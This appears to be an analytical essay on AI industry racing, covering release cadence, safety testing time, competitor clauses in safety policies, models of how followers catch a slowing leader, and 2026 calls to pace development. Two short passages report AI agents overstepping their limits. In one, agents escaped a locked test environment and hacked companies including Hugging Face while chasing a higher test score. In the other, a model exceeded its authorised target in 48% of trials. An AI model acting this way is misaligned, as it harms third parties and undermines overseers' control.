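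Four days after that post, OpenAI released o3-mini, which scores slightly higher than R1 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI had announced o3 in December, so o3-mini was probably almost ready when Altman posted. His promise may have brought the release forward by days or weeks, or not at all. The full o3, which would have shown OpenAI's lead much more clearly, didn't come out until 16 April.

In late February, OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 at $150 per million output tokens, two and a half times what it charged for o1, rather than simply trying to match R1's price. The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI* reports that Altman seemed to reject the idea that future advances would be any cheaper to produce.

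Meta, which was behind, reportedly set up engineering "war rooms" to work out DeepSeek's techniques, as Arbel and Tokson note. Anthropic released its reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February, but Amodei publicly responded to DeepSeek by arguing for tighter export controls, which would slow the follower down. Google began selling Gemini 2.0 Flash in February for $0.10 per million input tokens and released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which passed both R1 and o1, on 25 March. Most of these models must have been well under way before R1 appeared, so their release dates are weak evidence of how R1 changed anyone's plans.

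### Do companies release models faster now?

A longer series of dates is more informative. Most of the dates below come from Epoch AI's table, and the last OpenAI date comes from Rojas (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

| Models | Days between releases |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI: GPT-5 (7 August 2025), GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 (23 April 2026) | 98, 28, 56, 28, 49 |
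| OpenAI: GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November 2026) | 133, 75 |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 (22 May 2025), Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 (16 April 2026) | 75, 111, 73, 70 |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 March 2025), Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 February 2026) | 238, 93 |

The strongest evidence that AI companies race when rivals catch up is OpenAI's behaviour in late 2025. Google overtook OpenAI with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, five days after GPT-5.1 came out. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within another 23 days. That was 28 days after GPT-5.1, compared with 98 days between its previous two models.

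But starting the series at GPT-5 exaggerates the change. Between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5, OpenAI also released o3-mini, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o3, an average of one release every 47 days. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 the average was 52 days. OpenAI's models didn't improve noticeably faster either. They gained 7.2 ECI points in the 233 days from o1 to GPT-5 and 8.2 points in the 259 days from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, just under a point a month both times. The scores are uncertain by several points, so the true rate could have changed moderately.

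OpenAI's top models then came out less often. It released GPT-5.6 during the 133-day gap, so the three releases after GPT-5.5 took an average of 69 days each. According to OpenAI's list of releases, it filled the gaps with smaller models, launching GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. Counting those, it launched language models on five dates in the 75 days from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2. That isn't clearly faster than its pace that spring, when it launched models on at least five dates in 77 days.

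Google has sped up its releases more obviously than Anthropic. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). But the improvements between models were small. Neon scored one point more than Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis' index and cost about 17% less per task. Anthropic has kept a steadier pace. It released Fable 5.1 at the start of September and had Fable 5.2 on sale by 18 November, at most 78 days later, which is close to its usual interval for Opus.

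Launches by different companies also tend to bunch together. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day in February 2026 that Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and Neon came out a day after GPT-6.2. If the dates were independent, about one Opus release in ten would fall within two days of a numbered OpenAI flagship. Two of the five in the table did, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.1, which came out two days before GPT-5. This suggests the timing is linked, but five releases are too few to rule out luck. Moving a launch by two days to share the headlines also doesn't necessarily mean cutting testing.

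OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 shows signs of haste. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that early testers complained the model got stuck in unproductive loops and stopped before finishing tasks. OpenAI thought some testers had missed last-minute improvements. If so, it was still changing the model shortly before release, which would have left less time to test the final version.

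### How much time is left for safety testing?

In 2025, The Decoder cited reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Continual racing could explain this, but so could more efficient testing or smaller differences between successive models. A company that spends six weeks testing each of four models a year does as much testing in total as one that spends 24 weeks on a single model, but it is more likely to miss a problem that takes months to find.

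OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows some reuse of earlier safety work. Every model it covers must go through automated tests before release. Slower investigations, such as laboratory studies by outside experts, are required only when the company's safety advisers ask for them. An updated model doesn't need a new review if an existing report on safeguards already covers its potential risks. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards. This is a sensible way to save time when an update is minor, but it makes the company's judgement about what counts as minor more important, especially if it releases models in many small steps.

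Anthropic relaxed its testing schedule in October 2024, before R1 existed. Its first safety policy, from 2023, called for evaluations every three months, and one round finished three days late. The company extended the interval to six months because the old schedule had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

Companies can also publish reports after releasing the model. Anthropic (2026) published its report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on 10 February, five days after the model's release. That delay may not matter much, but outside review takes longer. Under its policy for the most capable models, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving its risk report if the public version leaves out important information. At its fastest release pace, OpenAI would have a new model on sale before a 30-day review finished.

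Tests are also becoming less conclusive. Anthropic said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models could do dangerous amounts of AI research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. A company in this position needs more time to test each model, so if it keeps the same schedule, it has to accept more uncertainty.

### Safety policies that depend on competitors

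The Preparedness Framework gained a clause about competitors in April 2025. It applies if another developer releases a model with a dangerous capability, such as substantial help with making biological weapons, but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that capability, provided that it:

- judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
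- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to prove it

The logic is that refusing to help an attacker achieves little if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause and to a change that made testing for disinformation risks voluntary.

Fast following makes the clause more likely to matter. Suppose OpenAI reaches a dangerous capability first and a rival releases an open-weight model with the same capability four months later. Users can remove the open model's safeguards, so OpenAI could soon argue that its own full protections no longer make much difference. If the lag were 18 months, OpenAI would have to wait 14 months longer to make that argument. It must still keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's, but that requires very little when the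 rival's model has no effective safeguards. OpenAI must also announce any use of the clause, so outsiders should find out.

Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when it dropped a safety pledge from its policy. As Semafor describes it, the company had pledged to stop training a model above a certain danger threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

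Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls this a collective action problem. If a careful company paused while others kept going, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this situation hadn't yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It weakened its promise because of what it expected rivals to do, much as a player in a preemption game moves early.

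The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* retains three narrower commitments. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

| Situation | Commitment |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
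| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for its safety | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt as cheaply | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires a delay when a close rival has weak safeguards, the situation fast following makes most likely. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. But a company whose rivals are usually weeks or a few months behind will rarely be bound by a promise to wait while it has a significant lead.

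Arbel and Tokson's argument implies nearly the opposite. They reason that a company with a short lead has little to lose by waiting. Anthropic's policy requires it to wait while its lead is long, but once rivals are close, it must wait only if all of them have strong safety measures that it hasn't yet matched. The difference may matter soon. In the policy's April version, one sign of a highly capable model was that AI had doubled the rate of progress, and METR estimated in October that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. But Anthropic revised the definition in July, so METR's estimate doesn't settle whether the company has crossed its own threshold.

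Google DeepMind's policy became more detailed over the same period. The company sharpened its definitions of critical capabilities in September 2025 and added a new kind of capability level to track in certain domains in April 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2025). These changes are hard to reconcile with the idea that close competition always makes companies cut back on safety, though they don't prove that anyone spends longer on tests.

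### What companies held back

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, even though a general release would have brought in money and shown how far ahead it was. It also kept its main protections when it dropped its pledge to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis that was initially rather negative about the change, says the company wasn't lowering any existing safeguards, which include filters for requests about chemical and biological weapons and rewards for people who find ways around those filters.

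OpenAI also first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, on 3 September 2026. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Business and Pro customers began to get it the next day. One day of limited access may help a company find technical faults, but it isn't much of a safety precaution.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 a day before Google released Neon. In that launch, OpenAI cut Astra's price and tightened its safeguards against hacking, even though the company expected the tighter safeguards to get in the way of some legitimate security work, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026).

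Some safety work helps a company compete. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test of whether a model exceeds its authority when given a difficult or impossible task. In OpenAI's own testing, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the product, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. Business customers badly want this kind of safety, since a company won't give an agent access to its computers if the agent ignores instructions. Competition could therefore improve this kind of safety while reducing effort on dangers that fall mainly on other people.

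A company can also hold back a release and still be racing, if it keeps developing at full speed. Before the public had heard of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff could use it to help build its successor.

### Why the evidence can't isolate short leads

Research has been getting faster for reasons that needn't involve rivals. OpenAI described GPT-5.3 Codex as its first model that was instrumental in creating itself, and METR attributes much of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI. If better tools let a team finish a model in half the time, it will probably release models more often even if no rival is close behind.

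The causation may also be reversed, with frequent releases producing short lags. Suppose two companies improve at the same steady rate, but each releases a model only once a year, six months after the other. The lead will change every six months. If both start releasing every month, the measured lag will fall to weeks, even though neither company is developing faster or has become better at copying.

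AI companies also face pressure from investors. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% at the end of July 2026, two weeks after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. However, 新智元's *OpenAI全球用户破10亿！全新模型Astra曝光，疑似GPT-6* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites the Wall Street Journal's explanation that OpenAI made the cuts because it felt threatened by Anthropic's private-market valuation. A company that wants to raise money has a reason to show growth however large its technical lead is.

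Governments push AI companies both to speed up and to slow down. American officials urge companies to beat China. Arbel and Tokson think this either puts real pressure on developers or gives them a convenient excuse to neglect safety. But 新智元 reported that OpenAI planned to release GPT-6 in August and that a US government review might delay it. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI explains how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, and says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. If a company keeps a safeguard because the law requires it, that safeguard shows little about how competition affects the company's choices.

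Companies' explanations don't establish whether competition caused their decisions, either. Anthropic said it dropped its pause pledge because of both "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Both reasons may be true, but a company that wanted to drop the pledge anyway would have reason to give the same explanation.

### What data would separate the causes?

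The most useful records would be the dates on which a company finished training each model, gave it to safety testers, began using it internally and released it. If the time between releases fell from 90 days to 70 because development took 40 days instead of 60, faster research would be the likely cause. If the company instead saved those 20 days by cutting testing from 30 days to 10, it would probably be rushing. Researchers would also need to know which tests the company ran and how many people worked on them, because AI can make testing faster too.

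To help determine whether rivals caused the rush, researchers could compare a company's release schedule from the day before a rival's surprise launch with what it did afterwards. If Altman's promise in January 2025 had a real effect, OpenAI's calendar from the week before should list later dates for the same models. One case wouldn't be enough, since schedules often slip, but dozens of launches at several companies might reveal a pattern. Launches that everyone expected would make a useful comparison, because companies should already have planned for them.

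The best test of whether short leads cause companies to rush would be an event that changed how far rivals lag without changing how quickly the leaders could do research. The new American limits on overseas chips might be such an event. If Chinese developers fall further behind in 2027, American companies will face less competition for their cheap models, the kind Chinese companies sell, but about as much as before for their most expensive ones. If short leads do cause rushing, testing times should then lengthen for the cheap models relative to the expensive ones. Only the companies have the records needed to check this, and Anthropic's redactions from METR's October assessment suggest that they would be reluctant to publish them.

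## What happens to the lead if the leader slows down?

Whether a leader can slow down and stay ahead depends mainly on how its followers make progress. They slow down with the leader if they advance by copying it, but keep going and overtake it if they advance by their own research. We can't tell which they are doing from how far behind they are today.

Real followers both do their own research and copy the leader, but the two have different effects if the leader slows down. Suppose two followers are six months behind and improving as fast as the leader, one entirely through its own research and the other only by copying. If the leader stops, the first catches up in about six months. The second gets closer but never passes the leader, because it runs out of things to copy.

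### A follower that copies and does its own research

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, combines the two sources of progress in one equation. Each month,

follower's progress = a + δ × gap

Here a is what the follower achieves through its own research, and the gap is the leader's capability minus the follower's. The second term is diffusion, with δ the fraction of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. If the leader halts when the gap is G, and a stays constant, the follower catches up after

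T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months. As an example, take a gap of 100 points, own research of 3.4 points a month, and diffusion that closes 13.3% of the gap each month. At first the follower gains 16.7 points a month. If the leader had been moving at that speed too, the lag was six months. After the leader halts, the chase goes like this:

| Months since the leader halted | Gap | Monthly gain from diffusion | Monthly gain from own research |
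| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

The follower gains less from copying as it catches up, because copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap. The follower closes more than two-thirds of the original gap in the first six months and needs another six to close the rest. By month nine, its own research contributes twice as much as copying.

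In Gan's full model, a follower that starts six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that stops advancing. The model assumes that research speeds up as AI models improve and computing power grows. The follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month through diffusion, which accounts for 81% of its initial progress.

The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements rather than measurements. They come from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development, and Gan works backwards from them to the 81%. With the simpler formula, a lag of four months and the same catch-up time would put diffusion's share at 94%, and a lag of eight months would put it at 58%. If the lag were six months but catching up took only eight months, the share would be 45%.

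Gan also calculates what happens if the follower does more of its own research, while keeping the lag at six months:

| Initial progress from diffusion | Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Months to catch a halted leader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 |
| None | 71% | 6.0 |
| None, with as much compute as the leader | 100% | 4.4 |

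The follower in the last row needs less than six months, even without copying anything, because computing power keeps growing and it makes the same progress with more chips than the leader had. A follower with equal compute that also copied would be even faster.

### Slowing without stopping

A leader that only slows down can do much better. In the 100-point example, if the leader continues at half speed, or 8.3 points a month, the gap shrinks until it settles at about 37 points, because the follower has less to copy and ends up moving at the leader's new speed. The lag settles at about four and a half months, not much less than the original six. Two years at half speed would delay the leader's progress by a year, twice the follower's original lag, but the leader would still be about 40 points ahead.

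If the leader slows to a tenth of full speed, however, it advances more slowly than the follower could through its own research alone, and the follower passes it after about 16 months. If both speeds stay constant, a leader keeps its lead indefinitely only if it advances at least as fast as the follower could without copying.

In Gan's full model, the leader can slow down a great deal without losing its lead. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so halving the speed means cutting research compute by three-quarters. At full speed, the leader spends half its compute on capability research. It could cut that share to about 0.86% and still stay ahead of a follower whose research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed. But the lead would shrink to almost nothing, leaving no time to react to a surprise. With a 2.5% share, the follower would always need at least 2.9 months to catch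 up if the leader then halted.

The timing of the leader's slowdown also matters. In Gan's scenario, which again rests on assumed inputs, a full-speed race between two countries ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. If the leader alone halts for the first 12 months and moves its research compute into safety, the risk falls to 29%. But if the leader follows a rule to slow down whenever its monthly risk gets too high, the overall risk rises to 97%. Most of that slowdown comes late, so a less careful follower catches up just when the technology is most dangerous.

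All three percentages assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country finishes developing the technology. If the follower's development stays dangerous after that, the early halt only lowers the risk from 99% to 94%, so a country could keep its lead throughout a slowdown and still gain little safety.

### Could the United States slow down alone?

*America First*, an essay from August 2026, suggests that if Chinese companies progress by distilling American models, slowing those models might slow AI everywhere, without the need for a treaty. The essay calls this speculation and asks for a way to measure how much of each foreign model's ability comes from American ones.

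Gan's equation partly supports the suggestion. A follower that gets most of its progress from diffusion slows down when the leader does, but not below the speed of its own research. Nobody knows that speed for Moonshot or DeepSeek, and estimates of how much they gain from distillation vary widely.

The essay also suggests that American companies could slow their public releases while continuing to advance internally. That would preserve their lead over distillers, but it wouldn't slow the research that worries people most. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Delaying the models' release to customers would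 not have prevented this.

On 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer argued that American companies should pace their development even if China won't agree to a deal. They therefore care more about the gap during a slowdown than the gap today. They list ways Chinese developers benefit from the US, including distillation, smuggled chips, purchased practice tasks for reinforcement learning, espionage, returning staff and research help from American models.

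If the leader slowed down, the gains from distillation would run out as the follower approached it, but smuggled chips would keep working, and so would American models that help Chinese engineers write code. In Gan's equation, both would count towards the follower's own research. Chinese progress could therefore depend heavily on the United States and still continue after American companies stopped.

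Gan's model gives some support to tilmanr and Schaeffer's focus on distillation. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time by 2.9 months, whereas halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3. But in the simpler formula, a 10% cut to either diffusion or the follower's own research adds about 0.6 months. The case for concentrating on distillation therefore depends on distillation being easier to restrict than chips, and the 2026 crackdown hasn't yet visibly changed measured lags.

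### Does a compute advantage make slowing affordable?

The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that this is the country's real advantage and that a lead of a few months is the wrong thing to protect. A leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The American company could use up some of its lead on safety and security work, then speed up again if necessary.

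In Gan's scenario, if the leader halts for three years while the follower continues, the follower passes it. But the follower then has nobody to copy, and its own research is slow. The leader restarts with three years of accumulated chips and still reaches the final milestone first, less than four months later. Losing the lead temporarily would be disastrous only if the follower could do something decisive while ahead.

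Parrack's numbers also suggest that Gan's follower is too weak to represent China. That follower's own research is only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. Under the square-root rule, a follower with a ninth of the leader's compute would do research at a third of the leader's speed, and one with 1/3.5 of the compute at just over half. In Gan's table, followers with those speeds catch a halted leader in roughly six to nine months instead of 12, which is still at least as long as the lag.

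Parrack adds that pacing might not slow progress much overall. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back weeks to months, and a steadier company might avoid such setbacks. Slowing down would also give American companies time to improve their security, and a lead of any length is worth little if China could steal it overnight.

Milder safety rules would reduce the lead far less than a slowdown would. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Scott Alexander considered laws that require companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test for and report dangerous abilities. He assumed that testing would cost $25 million, about a thousandth of the cost of training a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would raise this to about 1% of the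 training cost, and he allowed another 1% for the next set of rules. That 2% would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold.

Alexander equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. If every doubling of compute adds the same amount of time, his 2% would shorten America's lead by three to six days. He concedes that he could be wrong by a factor of ten, and that there might be ten such rules. If both were true, training costs would double and the advantage would fall to fivefold, a loss of roughly four to seven months. He says selling China advanced chips could do more damage, cutting the advantage to about twofold.

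Alexander's estimate is a good answer to people who say that any safety law will give China the lead. It doesn't apply to pacing, because a company that halves its research speed gives up far more than 2% of its research compute. He notes that most people who want a pause want China to pause too.

### The calls for pacing in 2026

A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), the signers wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports that they asked for an "international effort", which suggests they didn't expect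 one country to manage alone.

Willison (2026) reports that the letter had 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI also endorsed it as a company. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

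Amodei went further. In January he had thought slowing down was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped, according to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. By 12 September he had changed his mind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, cites the Hugging Face attack and the growing role of AI in building its successors. He proposes that:

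- companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do on its own
- companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult
- democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance

Amodei says that pacing doesn't mean halting, and that coordinated pacing needn't sacrifice the American lead. But he also argues, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

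This assumes that each month of delay uses up a month of the lead, which is about right if Chinese companies rely on their own research but too strict if they mostly copy. In the half-speed example, the leader falls a year behind its original schedule and still keeps its six-month lead. The difference matters for Amodei's plan because he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, but most estimates put the American lead at well under a year. To gain that much time, America would need a longer lead, China's cooperation or followers that depend heavily on copying.

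Altman and Elon Musk welcomed the September essay, but others objected for very different reasons. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, complained that the plan would help China. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei never explains what a lead is. China could be behind on benchmarks and ahead in factories or drones, and a slight advantage in one model doesn't amount to military domination. A very large American lead might also frighten China into acting before the lead became permanent.

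Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supports regulation but opposes self-regulation by the industry, especially if the company that is winning guides it. A slowdown that holds everyone's position fixed favours whoever is ahead when it begins, so Anthropic has a commercial interest in the idea. That interest doesn't make the idea wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to set the terms.

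In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlines legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. He also admits a tension in Anthropic's strategy, because leading gives a company more influence over its rivals' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has given up substantial parts of its commercial lead several times for the sake of its mission.

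Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan and agrees with Amodei that America has a large enough advantage over China to take reasonable precautions. He finds the argument for staying in front less convincing. Amodei concedes that a company can encourage better practices from second place, though less powerfully, and Mowshowitz thinks the extra influence of being first does not justify speeding up the race.

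### Why an agreement with China would get harder to keep

If both countries paused, the gap between them would stay the same, but the leader's time to react to cheating would shrink. Computing power would keep growing during the pause, so the later a follower secretly restarted, the faster it would catch up. In Gan's model, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of a joint pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

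The two countries would therefore need more and more monitoring to deter cheating. With Gan's invented payoffs, an agreement would remain worthwhile for both until about month 19. If monitoring cost half as much, it would last until about month 32, and if it cost twice as much, no agreement would be possible. These periods would be shorter if the follower had more compute of its own.

A freeze would also leave China permanently second, and *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept this. Salib thinks the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling", or holding China back, and to drop the threat in exchange for a deal in which both countries pace their AI development.

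### When only one company slows down

The case for slowing down alone is much weaker for a single American company than for the United States as a whole. Chinese distillers have less to copy if every American company slows down, but if only Anthropic does, they and everyone else can still copy OpenAI and Google.

Anthropic's closest rivals also have similar amounts of computing power, so they resemble the follower in the last row of Gan's table more than the one in the first. Gan's formula gives a catch-up time of about 2.6 months for a company with equal compute that is three months behind, even if it copies nothing. If only one company adopted Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, it could lose its entire lead.

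Copying is also easier between these companies because engineers who change jobs take with them knowledge that customers can't extract from a model's answers. Amodei worked at Google Brain and then OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, according to The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Recruitment can spread safety practices too. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in them.

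Anthropic used similar reasoning in June 2026, when it declined to call for an immediate pause by a single company. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic argued such a pause would change who leads without producing the broader deliberation it wanted. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, a company that paused alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its safety goals.

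But a single short pause sets a company back less than it seems to, because a company that falls behind can copy too. Suppose it pauses for a month and then returns to the same speed as an equally equipped rival. If it also closes 10.6% of the gap each month, like Gan's follower, it halves the gap in about six and a half months. It would recover faster if staff moved freely between the two companies.
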